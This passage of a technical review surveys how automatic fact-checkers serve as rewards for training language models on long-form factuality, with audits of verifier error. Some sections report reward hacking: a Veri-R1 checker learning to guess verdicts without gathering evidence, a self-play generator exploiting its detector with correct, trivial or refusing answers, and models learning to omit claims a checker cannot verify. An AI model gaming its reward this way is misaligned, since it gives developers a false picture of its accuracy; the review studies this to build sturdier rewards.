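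Before training, Chen, Asai and colleagues stored web pages from Google searches. Their prompts come from real conversations with OpenAI's models, and they used the existing answer to each prompt, which serves as its reference answer, as the search query. They dropped any prompt that yielded fewer than three pages. During training, keyword retrieval picks the eight stored passages that best match the new answer. Training therefore needs no live search, and the verifier gets passages from the full pages rather than snippets. The stored pages also stay the same, whereas live search results change over time.

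The drawback is that the stored pages suit the reference answer, so there may be no page about a battle that the model mentions but the reference leaves out. Chen, Asai and colleagues accept this because they expect relevant pages to expose most wrong answers. None of these sources is neutral, and Amatya and colleagues found that the choice of evidence source changed scores more than any training method they tested.

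### What to do when the search finds nothing

Song and colleagues had annotators label 320 claims using only the search results. The annotators labelled 55% as supported and 2.8% as contradicted. The results were inconclusive about some part of the claim for another 40%, and conflicted for the remaining 2.2%. VERISCORE counts all but the supported claims as "unsupported", which puts factual precision at 55%. A checker that rejected only contradicted claims would pass 95–97% of them, depending on how it treated conflicting results.

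The biography of Yo-Yo Ma from the first section shows what each rule gets wrong. Suppose that Ma has performed at the Sydney Opera House, that the bestselling albums with Lang Lang do not exist, and that the evidence mentions neither.

| Claim | True? | Evidence | Counting support | Counting contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma was born in 1951 | No | Gives 1955 | Fails | Fails |
| Ma has performed at the Sydney Opera House | Yes | Silent | Fails | Passes |
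| Ma made bestselling albums with Lang Lang | No | Silent | Fails | Passes |
| Share that passes | 1/3 | | 0/3 | 2/3 |

Each rule misjudges one claim. A model trained to make only supported claims learns to drop the concert along with the albums, and to prefer facts that are easy to find. If it is trained only to avoid contradicted claims, it has no reason to drop the albums. Inventions about obscure subjects are then the least likely to be penalized, because few pages could contradict them.

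The argument for counting contradictions is that a failed search does less damage. If all the retrieved documents are irrelevant, they contradict nothing, so every answer to the prompt gets the same reward. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from that prompt, which is better than learning from a misleading reward. If the reward counts supported claims instead, one answer can score higher than another just because the search happened to find pages for its claims.

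This kind of reason led Chen, Asai and colleagues to reward answers based only on whether the evidence contradicts anything in them, although they define a correct answer as one the evidence fully supports. They apply the test to the answer as a whole. When they instead scored the share of claims without a contradiction, the model shifted towards correct but less relevant statements, and its rating for overall answer quality fell. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, a long answer earns the factual part of its reward only if the reference material supports every claim.

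The absence of a claim from a source is sometimes good evidence that the claim is false. PerplexityAI listed *Cleopatra* (1934) among the notable films of the actress Julia Faye, but her Wikipedia article does not mention the film and the film's article does not mention her. A person who has read both pages can reasonably conclude that the claim is false, but a verifier given only five passages cannot, because the rest of the article might support it. This makes it hard to design a rule that distinguishes omissions that are evidence against a claim from ordinary gaps.

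### The models that do the verifying

Claim checking needs documents because language models accept plausible claims too readily. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge claims without search. Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 69% of the unsupported claims in one test set and 42% in another. The first set's labels come from VERISCORE, so some of the claims Claude accepted may be true ones for which VERISCORE found no evidence. People labelled the second set, and a false acceptance rate of 42% is still far too high for a training signal.

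The verifiers that researchers have used in training vary a good deal in size:

| Study | Verifier | Evidence | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | Llama-1-7B, fine-tuned for fact-checking | Wikipedia article on the subject | Before training |
| Lin and colleagues | Llama 7B, fine-tuned on a broad set of tasks | Ten Wikipedia passages per answer | Before training |
| Chen, Kulikov and colleagues | Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Up to ten search results per claim | During training |
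| Chen, Asai and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | Eight stored passages per answer | During training |

Lin and colleagues compared several versions of their checker before choosing one. Each version ranked a set of answers by the number of errors it found. They used Kendall's tau (1 means the same order, 0 means no relation) to compare each ranking with one based on human annotations. The 7-billion-parameter verifier reached 0.32 with five passages and 0.34 with ten. A 70-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned to follow instructions and grade answers did slightly worse, at 0.28 and 0.31. With ten passages, checking whole sentences instead of claims lowered the smaller verifier's result from 0.34 to 0.25.

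Checking claims separately and using ten passages worked better, but even the best checker agreed only weakly with people about which answers contained more errors. The comparison also gives little reason to think that larger verifiers are better. Later studies nevertheless use larger models that are also several generations newer, up to GPT-OSS-120B in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*.

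To guard against overfitting to a particular verifier, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B only for the reward and measured the final results with the original VERISCORE, which runs on different, smaller models. But both versions follow the same procedure, so a weakness in it would affect both the reward and the evaluation.

### Why speed decides what training is possible

Tian and colleagues could score their roughly 8,400 training answers once, before DPO began, but a slow checker delays every step of GRPO. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues report that the original VERISCORE takes about two minutes per answer. Checking the roughly 16,000 answers in their training run one after another would take 22 days at that speed, compared with 22 hours at five seconds per answer.

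Most of the delay comes from the number of separate steps. In *VERIFASTSCORE*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) found that VERISCORE takes 60 steps to check a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims: 14 calls to the model that extracts claims, 23 web searches and 23 calls to the verifier. They measured an average of 21.4 seconds for the searches and 83.0 seconds for the model calls.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues kept all of these steps but parallelized the work within each one. Their system extracts claims from every sentence in one batch, runs the searches concurrently, and then verifies all the claims in another batch. This brought the average time to under five seconds, but it required eight copies of the 70-billion-parameter model running on 32 H100 GPUs. They used another 32 GPUs to update the model they were training and eight to generate its answers. A group that can't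 afford this much hardware has to reduce the amount of work that checking requires.

VERIFASTSCORE merges claim extraction and verification. It searches the web with each sentence of the answer, without first splitting it into claims, and joins the snippets into one text of about 4,000 tokens. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B takes this text and the answer as input and outputs all the claims with their labels in one pass. Rajendhran and colleagues trained the model on VERISCORE's output. Its scores for single answers correlate with VERISCORE's at 0.80, compared with 0.33 for GPT-4o given the same task and a few examples. However, this correlation is across answers to many different prompts. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, which probably differ less, so the agreement could be lower in training.

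The average time fell to 13.5 seconds for search and 9.5 seconds for the model, and the search bill fell by 39%. Rajendhran and colleagues report that the method is 6.6 times as fast overall, although these average times give about 4.5 times (23.0 seconds against 104.4). They still consider the method less suited to reinforcement learning, because the model has to read a long text and write a long list for every answer. They also trained a version for reinforcement learning that outputs only a score, but dropped it after it reached just 45% accuracy on the test answers. Chen, Asai and colleagues shorten the output by asking for a single verdict on the whole answer, and report two to four times the throughput of a reward based on VERISCORE.

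By 2026, researchers were working on the searches, which take up more than half of VERIFASTSCORE's time. Checkers that search separately for every claim keep finding the same pages. In tests by Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, between 23.5% and 66.5% of the links that earlier systems retrieved for an answer were repeats. Their checker, EAVer, uses a single model to manage the whole process. The model groups claims about the same person or event and assigns each claim a confidence level. If any claim in a group is rated below high confidence, the model runs a search for the group and writes a short summary of the results, which it can reuse for later claims.

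EAVer averaged 3.1 searches per answer, compared with 15.6 for VERIFASTSCORE, 19.2 for VERISCORE and 106.9 for SAFE, and it matched the reference labels better than all three. The time saved may be proportionally smaller than the reduction in searches, because EAVer has to wait for one search before it can decide on the next, while Chen, Kulikov and colleagues run theirs all at once. EAVer also avoids some searches by labeling a group of claims from the model's internal knowledge, without retrieving evidence, when it is highly confident about every claim in the group. FaStFact takes a similar shortcut.

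## How often the checker is wrong, and what its errors do to training

To measure how often a checker is wrong, researchers compare its labels with those people give the same claims. Min and colleagues did this for biographies written by InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI. Two freelancers independently labeled a tenth of the biographies and agreed on 96% of the claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for PerplexityAI.

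Min and colleagues then tested FACTSCORE by comparing its estimate of each system's overall precision with the human figure, and by measuring how well it found individual unsupported claims. For the second test they used an ordinary F1 score, unrelated to F1@K, which combines the share of flagged claims that are unsupported with the share of unsupported claims that the checker flags. The table covers two verifiers, both of which use retrieved passages. The Llama version also includes the extra test that hides each token in turn.

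| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, human labels | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Precision, Llama 7B as verifier | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| Precision, ChatGPT as verifier | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| F1 on unsupported claims, Llama 7B | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| F1 on unsupported claims, ChatGPT | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| F1 from flagging every claim | 71.4 | 58.3 | 30.9 |

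No single verifier in the table has an error of less than two points for all three systems, although FACTSCORE is known for that figure. The Llama verifier scores PerplexityAI 9.9 points too low, and the ChatGPT verifier scores ChatGPT's own biographies 6.8 points too high.

ChatGPT judges individual claims more accurately than Llama, yet it gives the worse estimate for two of the three systems. Most of its mistakes are approvals of unsupported claims, so they add up instead of cancelling out. Llama makes more mistakes, but on answers from InstructGPT and ChatGPT they go in both directions and largely cancel out. This works for an evaluation, which averages over thousands of claims. Training compares single answers with a few dozen claims each, so errors have much less chance to cancel. A small error in the average is therefore a poor guide to how well a checker will work as a reward.

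*LLMpedia* (2026) also relies on errors canceling out. An expert reviewed 99 of a language model's verdicts on encyclopedia entries by GPT-5-mini, and agreed with roughly nine in ten of the "supported" and "insufficient evidence" verdicts. Agreement was lowest on "refuted", because the expert and the model often differed on whether the evidence contradicted a claim or just didn't mention it. Even after errors canceled out, the expert's review changed the number of supported claims by 4 in 33, or 12%. The expert saw each verdict before judging it, which probably raised the agreement.

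### When people and checkers disagree

Wei and colleagues compared SAFE's verdicts with labels that Min and colleagues had collected from freelancers, and the two agreed on 72% of about 16,000 claims. Wei and colleagues then re-examined 100 of the disagreements and decided that SAFE was right in 76. Some of the disagreement arose because the freelancers had checked claims against Wikipedia while SAFE searched the web. Song and colleagues object that a test on biographies alone doesn't show that SAFE works on other kinds of text.

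Later work has also traced some of SAFE's errors to its searches. SAFE sends five queries to Google for each claim, and the results often repeat each other. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) describes a case in which repetitive and misleading snippets led SAFE to accept that the film *City of God* had been nominated for 50 Academy Awards. The paper's own checker, BAFE, sends one query and reads the top five results more carefully. It judged this claim correctly and agreed with human labels more often than SAFE did.

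OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a similar comparison on a wider range of text. A language model with web access looked for factual errors in answers to prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. People independently assessed the claims it extracted and agreed with it on 75% of them. OpenAI inspected the disagreements and found that the model tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did. The card does not report how many claims they assessed or how often they agreed with each other.

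These re-examinations suggest that a checker can be more thorough than a hurried annotator. But they cover only the disagreements, so they can't reveal claims that the checker and the annotator both got wrong. The developers were also judging their own checkers. Adding the disputes that SAFE won to the original 72% therefore wouldn't give a reliable measure of its accuracy.

People also disagree for good reasons. Min and colleagues examined the claims on which their two freelancers differed and attributed only 21% of the disagreements to plain mistakes. About 70% were debatable. One claim called Gerhard Fischer an inventor, as the title of his Wikipedia article does, but he commercialized the metal detector and did not invent it. Another called the actor Chadwick Boseman a producer, though he had produced one music video.

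Strictness also varies among newer models. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), two annotators agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labeled. The judge models agreed with the first annotator on 80.4% to 90.2% of a larger sample. GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that this annotator considered supported, apparently because it was stricter about overstatement, while Grok 4.1 Fast was more lenient. A model would therefore learn a different standard depending on which of these two judges was used to train it.

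### An audit of 300 claims

Amatya and colleagues ran the audit closest to factuality training. They tested VERISCORE on answers from a base model and from five versions of it trained with different factuality methods. They took 50 claims from each of the six models, at most one per answer. Of the 300 claims, 200 came from biographies and 100 from answers to other fact-seeking prompts. Within each group, they balanced the sample between claims that VERISCORE had accepted and rejected, and between claims that another model had labeled relevant and irrelevant.

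Two of the authors labeled the claims independently, without seeing the automatic labels. They saw the prompt, the claim, the sentence it came from, the neighboring sentences, and up to ten search results. For biographies, they also saw up to ten passages from the person's Wikipedia article. Using only this evidence, they could answer "supported", "not supported" or "cannot tell". The comparison counts "cannot tell" as unsupported, as VERISCORE does. Both annotators judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims.

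The first row below shows how often the two annotators agreed with each other. The other rows use only the claims they agreed on.

| | Support, web search | Support, Wikipedia | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators agree with each other | 78% | 82% | 84% |
| Automatic label matches their consensus | 84% | 78% | 86% |
| "Supported" or "relevant" labels confirmed | 97% | 76% | 99% |
| "Unsupported" or "irrelevant" labels confirmed | 65% | 78% | 55% |

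When VERISCORE accepts a claim based on web search, it is almost always right. But about a third of the claims it rejects are supported by the search results it was given, so it probably underestimates factual precision. The relevance filter is even less reliable when it removes something, so the drop in precision after filtering overstates how much irrelevant material the answers contain.

The 84% is somewhat inflated because it leaves out the claims on which the annotators disagreed, which are likely to be harder. VERISCORE matched the first annotator on 80% of claims and the second on 75%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.65 between VERISCORE and the consensus and 0.50 between the two annotators. Because the annotators agreed so loosely with each other, a checker cannot do much better than this on the test.

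The audit also measures only how well VERISCORE judges claims against the search results. If the results didn't support a true claim, the annotators counted its rejection as correct. Failed searches may be the larger problem. When Min and colleagues examined 30 mistakes by FACTSCORE with ChatGPT as the verifier, 70% occurred because the retrieved passages contained no direct evidence for or against the claim. In another 17%, the right passage was retrieved, but other passages led ChatGPT to the wrong verdict.

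### Different runs and different sources

Amatya and colleagues also ran VERISCORE twice on the same answers. Fewer than half of the answers yielded the same list of claims both times, so differences in claim extraction alone can change an answer's score. In a separate test with a checker based on SAFE, they evaluated one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts. The two F1@100 scores differed by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to 5.0. A gain of two or three points from training could easily be noise on a test of that size.

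Changing the evidence had a much larger effect. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the claims from the biographies with the same verifier, using the person's article in a 2023 copy of Wikipedia as evidence. The base model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%, and precision fell by about 20 points for every method that produced long answers. The articles supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. Nearly all the claims supported by Wikipedia were also supported on the web.

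The change also altered the ranking of the methods, not just their scores. FLAME and the reinforcement learning method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues scored slightly below the base model with web search and above it with Wikipedia, and the difference was statistically significant for the second method. A researcher could therefore conclude that this training had helped or had done nothing, depending on whether the checker used Wikipedia or web search.

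### How wrong labels become wrong rankings

We can use the audit's error rates to estimate what share of true and false claims the checker would accept during training. Suppose VERISCORE accepts 60 of 100 claims. If 97% of the accepted claims and 35% of the 40 rejected claims are true, there are about 58 + 14 = 72 true claims in total. The checker therefore accepts about 58 of 72 true claims (81%) and about 2 of 28 false ones (6.5%, using unrounded counts).

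A model that learned to leave out exactly the claims this checker rejects would lose 26 false claims and 14 true ones. The share of its claims that are true would rise from 72% to 97%, but it would lose a fifth of its true claims.

Training usually depends on which of several answers scores higher. Suppose two answers to the same prompt make 20 claims each, with 16 true in the first and 14 in the second. On average, the checker accepts 13.2 claims from the first and 11.7 from the second, but each count typically varies by one or two. The checker ranks the pair correctly about two thirds of the time, scores the worse answer higher roughly one time in five, and gives a tie one time in seven. If the second answer had only 10 true claims, it would score higher in just over 1% of pairs. This is a reason to build preference pairs from answers whose scores are far apart.

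The calculation rests on several assumptions:

- "True" means that the evidence supports the claim according to both annotators.
- The audit's rates hold for ordinary answers, even though the sample was balanced and the disputed claims are left out.
- The checker extracts the same 20 claims every time.
- Each error is independent of the others and of what the claim is about.

The last assumption matters most. Let *a* be the chance that the checker accepts a true claim and *b* the chance that it accepts a false one. If a share *p* of an answer's claims are true, the expected score is

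$$b+(a-b)\,p$$

Here *a* is 0.81 and *b* is 0.065, so a difference of 10 points in the share of true claims becomes about 7.4 points in the expected score. The more accurate answer still has the higher expected score as long as *a* is greater than *b*. Random errors like these average out over enough prompts, but they mean training needs more answers to learn the same thing.

Random errors also make equally accurate answers score differently. If two answers each have 14 true claims out of 20, the same checker gives them different scores about four times out of five. Versions of GRPO that divide by the standard deviation make this worse, because they can turn small differences caused only by noise into advantages as large as those from real differences in accuracy.

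### Errors that training can learn

Systematic errors don't average out, because *a* and *b* depend on the kind of claim. Suppose a checker accepts 90% of true claims about a politician's time in office but only 50% of true claims about her childhood, which few websites cover. Ten true claims about her time in office earn nine points on average, and ten about her childhood earn five. Scoring more answers doesn't remove this difference, so the model learns to leave out her childhood, even if that is what the user wanted to know.

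Rare subjects are probably the most common source of such errors. Few pages cover them, those pages are hard to find, and a search may return someone else with a similar name. Even the freelancers working for Min and colleagues disagreed in some cases because one page was about Carlos Alfonso and another about Carlos J. Alfonso. Training on the resulting labels can make a model more cautious about obscure people than its knowledge justifies. This caution may look like an improvement because models do make more errors about these people.

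A checker that relies on a stored copy of its evidence can misjudge claims about later events. With the December 2021 copy of Wikipedia that Lin and colleagues used, it would reject the statement that Charles III is the British king and accept that Elizabeth II is the reigning monarch. A reward based on this checker would teach the model to give outdated answers, and an evaluation with the same copy would count those answers as a gain in factuality.

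The label for a disputed claim depends on which side the search happens to find. If all ten results take the same side, a claim for that side passes. Min and colleagues say that FACTSCORE is not suitable for debatable facts or for sources that often conflict. General prompts used in reinforcement learning will inevitably involve some of each.

The sources can also be wrong. Wikipedia's article on the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala said that the film *Kick* had brought him "various debutant director awards", but a table in the same article listed only one, and the news article cited for the sentence did not support it. If a model repeated the sentence, a checker that retrieved it without the table would find the claim supported.

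Verifiers tend to accept claims that sound plausible. This is especially a problem if the verifier and the model in training learned from similar data, because the verifier may then miss the mistakes the model is most likely to make.

### Training better checkers

One way to reduce these errors is to train a model specifically for checking. The best-known early example is MiniCheck (Tang and colleagues, 2024), a small model trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. It matched GPT-4 at deciding whether a given document supports a claim. Its developers also assembled LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that combines 11 sets of human-labeled claims and is still in use. The benchmark's score is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects.

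Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report in *GauntletScore* that progress on this benchmark has been modest. In November 2026, the best single model on the leaderboard had a balanced accuracy of 79.45%. GauntletScore, a commercial system that combines three models and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree, reached 79.51%. The benchmark supplies the document for each claim, so none of these errors come from search. Results also vary greatly by dataset, with GauntletScore scoring 90.6% on one and 60.0% on another.

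Two of the three models in GauntletScore, used alone, each accept about 89% of supported claims and catch about 67% of unsupported ones. VERISCORE showed the opposite pattern in the audit, where wrong acceptances were rare and wrong rejections common. In the example of two answers with 16 and 14 true claims, a checker with the GauntletScore models' rates would score the worse answer higher in nearly one pair in four. When both models were highly confident that a claim was supported, they were right 98.7% of the time, but this covered only a fifth of the claims. A reward that used only those verdicts would contain far fewer errors but leave most of each answer unscored.

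Some of the remaining errors may be in the benchmark's labels. GPT-5.2 scores 86.1 on a cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact, but that score is macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the two labels), so it can't be compared directly with balanced accuracy.

*Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train checkers with 3 billion parameters to search for evidence themselves. The model makes a plan, runs up to three searches in a fixed collection of documents, and gives a verdict with the evidence it relied on. During training with GRPO, it earns points for giving the correct verdict, choosing the right evidence and following the required format.

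A model can guess the right verdict without finding all the evidence, for example by confirming only one part of a claim. He et al. therefore give the full reward for a correct "support" or "refute" verdict only if the model has found all the evidence that human annotators marked as necessary. The model gets half the reward if it has found more than half of that evidence, and nothing otherwise. Without this rule, the share of answers in which the Qwen model found all the evidence fell sharply after about 60 training steps, which suggests that it had learned to take a shortcut.

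The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-3B before and after training on data from the first two sets only. "Both correct" means the verdict and the evidence were right.

| Test set | Both correct, before → after | Verdict correct, before → after | Verdict correct, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 16.9% → 28.9% | 49.6% → 61.2% | 65.0% |
| EX-FEVER | 17.6% → 31.7% | 42.7% → 61.1% | 54.8% |
| FEVER | 19.0% → 49.1% | 62.8% → 69.6% | 74.3% |
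| SciFact | 22.8% → 38.8% | 54.4% → 63.4% | 75.0% |
| HoVer | 46.3% → 53.7% | 62.3% → 63.7% | 73.6% |

The headline gain of 30 points is in the combined measure on FEVER. A factuality reward depends on the verdict, which improved by only 1.4 to 9.0 points on the three datasets not used in training. HoVer has two equally common verdicts, so its score of 63.7% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. He and colleagues also removed the examples that GPT-4o failed to get completely right when given the evidence, about 30% of the total, so the remaining claims are probably clearer than those in ordinary answers.

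*Hallucination Self-Play* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness of checkers like MiniCheck, which learn from a fixed set of synthetic errors that become too easy as the checker improves. It trains two copies of one model against each other. The generator reads a document and writes an answer containing a hallucination, and the detector tries to spot it. The generator's reward is one minus the share of ten attempts in which the detector succeeds, so if the detector catches a hallucination three times in ten, the reward is 0.7. The reward is zero if the detector never catches the hallucination, because the detector could not learn from it.

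On RAGTruth, a benchmark of answers based on supplied documents, a 7-billion-parameter detector that reasons before giving its verdict reached an average F1 of 72.9 after one round of self-play and 74.3 after three. GPT-4o with the same kind of reasoning scored 74.5. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a detector of the same size on human labels to answer without reasoning. It scored 78.9, and one round of self-play raised that to 80.5. Self-play improved both detectors, but human labels contributed more.

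Repeated rounds seem to be useful because the errors change from one round to the next. On the cleaned version of LLM-AggreFact, a 4-billion-parameter detector improved from 82.5 to 83.8 and then to 84.4 over two rounds with a changing generator. When the generator stayed the same, the detector reached 83.3 after the first round but fell to 73.6 after the second.

Self-play also shows how quickly a model can exploit a checker. The generator can earn a high reward by answering correctly, because the detector rightly finds no hallucination and the system counts this as a missed hallucination. Yang and colleagues blocked this by requiring each answer to omit the known correct answer or to name something that appears in neither the question nor the document. The generator then began to write trivial answers or refuse to answer, so they penalized those too. When they removed the requirement, the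 generator's average reward rose to 1.0, and none of the ten answers they inspected contained a hallucination.

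## Scoring claims by what a model already knows

The checkers described so far compare claims with documents. Other methods score claims by what a model itself appears to know, so they don't need a search for each new answer. They assume that a model's answers vary more where it lacks knowledge. A model that knows where Yo-Yo Ma was born should name the same city every time it is asked, while one that has to guess will probably name different cities.

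The usual measure of this variation is semantic entropy. As *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) describes it, researchers sample several answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, and calculate the entropy of the groups' probabilities. The entropy is zero if all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they spread over more groups.

Decent evidence supports the premise. Tian and colleagues rely on earlier findings that a model's confidence in a short answer correlates strongly with the chance that the answer is correct. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) cites studies in which models that abstained when uncertain hallucinated less and lost few correct answers.

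However, the main result of *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* was that models produced some hallucinations with high certainty even though they knew the right answer, which counts against the premise. The same hallucinations recurred in different settings, and existing remedies did little to reduce them. *Semantic Energy* (2025) points out that if a model's wrong answers all mean the same thing, their semantic entropy is zero and they pass as reliable. Varied answers are therefore stronger evidence that a model doesn't know something than consistent answers are that it does.

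### Twenty answers to one question

Tian and colleagues turned the premise into a training signal they call FactTune-MC, for "model confidence". After extracting the claims, GPT-3.5 rewrites each one as a question. The question has to be unambiguous, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", because "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might produce "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, even from a model that has no uncertainty about his instrument.

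A language model then answers the question 20 times, and a program groups the equivalent answers. The claim's score is the fraction of the 20 answers that fall in the largest group, and the text's score is the average of its claims' scores. The table shows scores for four claims from the biography of Ma, based on invented counts.

| Claim in the biography | Twenty answers to the question | Score | Share agreeing with the claim |
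|---|---|---|---|
| Ma was born in 1951 (false) | 1955 (9), 1951 (5), 1953 (3), three other years | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Ma was born in Paris (true) | Paris (17), three other cities | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Ma is a flutist (false) | Cello (18), violin (2) | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| Ma made bestselling albums with Lang Lang (false) | Emanuel Ax (6), Bobby McFerrin (4), Lang Lang (3), seven other names | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Average | | 0.63 | 0.31 |

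FactTune-MC does not use the last column. It scores a claim by how sure the model is of its most common answer, whether or not the claim agrees with that answer. The false claim about the flute gets the highest score in the table because the model is sure that Ma plays the cello. If another biography calls him a cellist, GPT-3.5 will probably write the same question and that claim will get the same score, so the model learns nothing about his instrument from the pair.

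In practice this may not matter much, because a model that answers "cello" 18 times out of 20 will seldom write "flutist". The score mainly rewards answers that stay on subjects the model knows well. It can also come from a different model than the one being trained. Tian and colleagues took all their confidence samples from Llama-1-7B, even when they were training Llama-2.

The researchers compared several versions of the method by training on the scores from each and measuring factual precision. These tests used 12 samples per question instead of 20. The simplest version skips the questions and resamples names in the original text, or noun phrases in medical answers. They also compared grouping answers with GPT-3.5 to grouping them with a program that treats two answers as equal if they contain the same words, ignoring common ones such as "the".

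| What the model resamples | Grouping | Score | Biographies | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names or noun phrases | String matching | Entropy | 69.3% | 66.0% |
| Names or noun phrases | String matching | Largest share | 69.3% | 67.3% |
| Answers to questions | String matching | Entropy | 81.0% | 71.1% |
| Answers to questions | String matching | Largest share | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Answers to questions | GPT-3.5 | Entropy | 77.8% | 66.1% |
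| Answers to questions | GPT-3.5 | Largest share | 79.4% | 66.8% |

Turning claims into questions helped a lot for biographies and little for medical answers. Neither scoring by the most common answer's share nor scoring by entropy was consistently better. Unlike that share, entropy depends on how the remaining answers are spread. If ten of twenty answers are "cello", the largest share is half whether the other ten are all "viola" or all different instruments, but entropy is much lower when they are all "viola".

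String matching beat GPT-3.5 in all four comparisons, although GPT-3.5 can recognize that differently worded answers mean the same thing. Tian and colleagues suspect that string matching errs consistently in one direction, which does little harm when training only compares scores, while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions and adds noise. String matching leaves paraphrases in separate groups, which should make it overestimate the entropy, but they write that it underestimates it. Their explanation works in either case. Grouping with GPT-3.5 did preserve more detail in biographies, with 13.7 correct claims per answer against 12.2 when both methods used the largest group's share of answers as the score.

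Training on these scores improved factual precision for both biographies and medical answers, though less than training on scores based on Wikipedia. This is further evidence that a model's confidence in a claim partly indicates whether the claim is true.

### Asking the model whether a claim is true

Sampling tests what a model says, but a model may recognize a mistake that it would still make when writing. In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) therefore ask the model to judge its own claims. GPT-3.5 again extracts the claims and writes a question for each. The model being trained then sees the question, with the claim as a "proposed answer", and chooses between "A. True" and "B. False". The probability it gives to "A" is the claim's score. Each answer's average claim score determines its rank among several answers to the same prompt, and the top-ranked answers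 become the preferred ones in DPO pairs.

This method scores the claim itself, so it avoids the quirk in FactTune-MC. A model that encodes the fact that Ma is a cellist can give a low score to the claim that he is a flutist. But the 7-billion-parameter Llama models that Zhang and colleagues used were overconfident about their own claims.

To correct this, they trained the model to judge answers to questions with known solutions. The model answered each question several times, and a separate program labeled an answer correct if it and the known solution entailed each other. The model then learned to prefer "True" for the correct answers and "False" for the others. Repeated answers stayed in the training data, so answers the model gave often counted more. The questions came from about 50,000 Wikipedia-based prompts and 32,500 multiple-choice prompts.

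With this extra training, the method raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, by roughly 13%, but it raised FACTSCORE on biographies by only about 4%. The method also beat the version without the extra training by about 4% on biographies, which implies that the model's untrained judgements were of little use as a reward for long answers. Zhang and colleagues also report that their method scored higher than FactTune-MC on biographies. But their method was trained on tens of thousands of known answers and FactTune-MC was not, so the comparison doesn't show that judging is better than sampling.

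### Rewarding coverage as well as confidence

A reward based only on confidence encourages a model to say less. Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, add a reward for including facts the base model knows. The preparation relies on Wikipedia, so their description of the method as free of external knowledge is true only of the reinforcement learning.

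Before training, the base model answers every prompt, a smaller model extracts the claims, and Qwen2.5-72B checks each claim against ten passages from a July 2025 copy of Wikipedia. For the 14-billion-parameter model, Wikipedia supported 80% of about 693,000 claims, refuted 4%, and lacked enough evidence to judge the rest.

The supported claims become a checklist for each prompt. A filter removes duplicates and unimportant facts, leaving 11 items on average. The supported and refuted claims also train the self-assessment module, a copy of the base model that learns to estimate whether a claim is true without looking anything up. On balanced tests, where guessing would score 50%, the modules for three model sizes were right 82–83% of the time.

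During training, a second small model compares each answer with the checklist. Let C be the number of items the answer states correctly, X the number it contradicts and M the number it leaves out. The self-assessment module gives every claim in the answer a probability of being true, and p̄ is the average. With the weights that worked best, the factual part of the reward is

$$R=\frac14\cdot\frac{C}{C+X+M}+\frac14\cdot\frac{C}{C+X}+\frac12\,\bar p$$

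Suppose the checklist has 11 items. If an answer states seven correctly, contradicts one and omits three, and p̄ is 0.80, the reward is 0.16 + 0.22 + 0.40 = 0.78. An invented claim about something not on the checklist affects only the last term. Li and colleagues add a small reward for general quality and penalties for excessive length and bad formatting, and train with GRPO.

They also tested the two parts separately on Qwen2.5-14B. LongWiki is a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, and recall on it is measured against a target of 32 supported claims. The last column shows how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's on LongFact, another set of prompts for long answers.

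| Factual part of the reward | FACTSCORE | LongWiki precision | LongWiki recall | Preferred to base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 46.8% | 43.5% | 66.1% | |
| Checklist only | 48.8% | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Both, weighted as above | 61.2% | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |
| Self-assessment only | 69.6% | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |

The module alone gives by far the highest precision, but it nearly halves recall, and GPT-4.1 usually rates the base model's answers higher. Adding the checklist prevents this but lowers precision somewhat. The very high preference rates are partly due to the weak base model, which had only been pre-trained and was prompted with ten examples.

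The method improved coverage more than accuracy when training started from a version of the model already trained to follow instructions, which is a harder test. FACTSCORE rose from 61.1% to 65.0% and LongFact precision from 78.8% to 80.8%, while LongFact recall, with a target of 64 supported claims, rose from 41.2% to 68.6%. Qwen2.5-72B verified claims for both the training labels and the final tests, so its mistakes could have influenced the measured gains.

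### Reading the model's internal activations

A model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, may contain information about its uncertainty that it doesn't express in words. A probe is a small classifier trained to read such information from the activations. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes to train Gemma-3-12B-IT to withdraw or correct its false claims.

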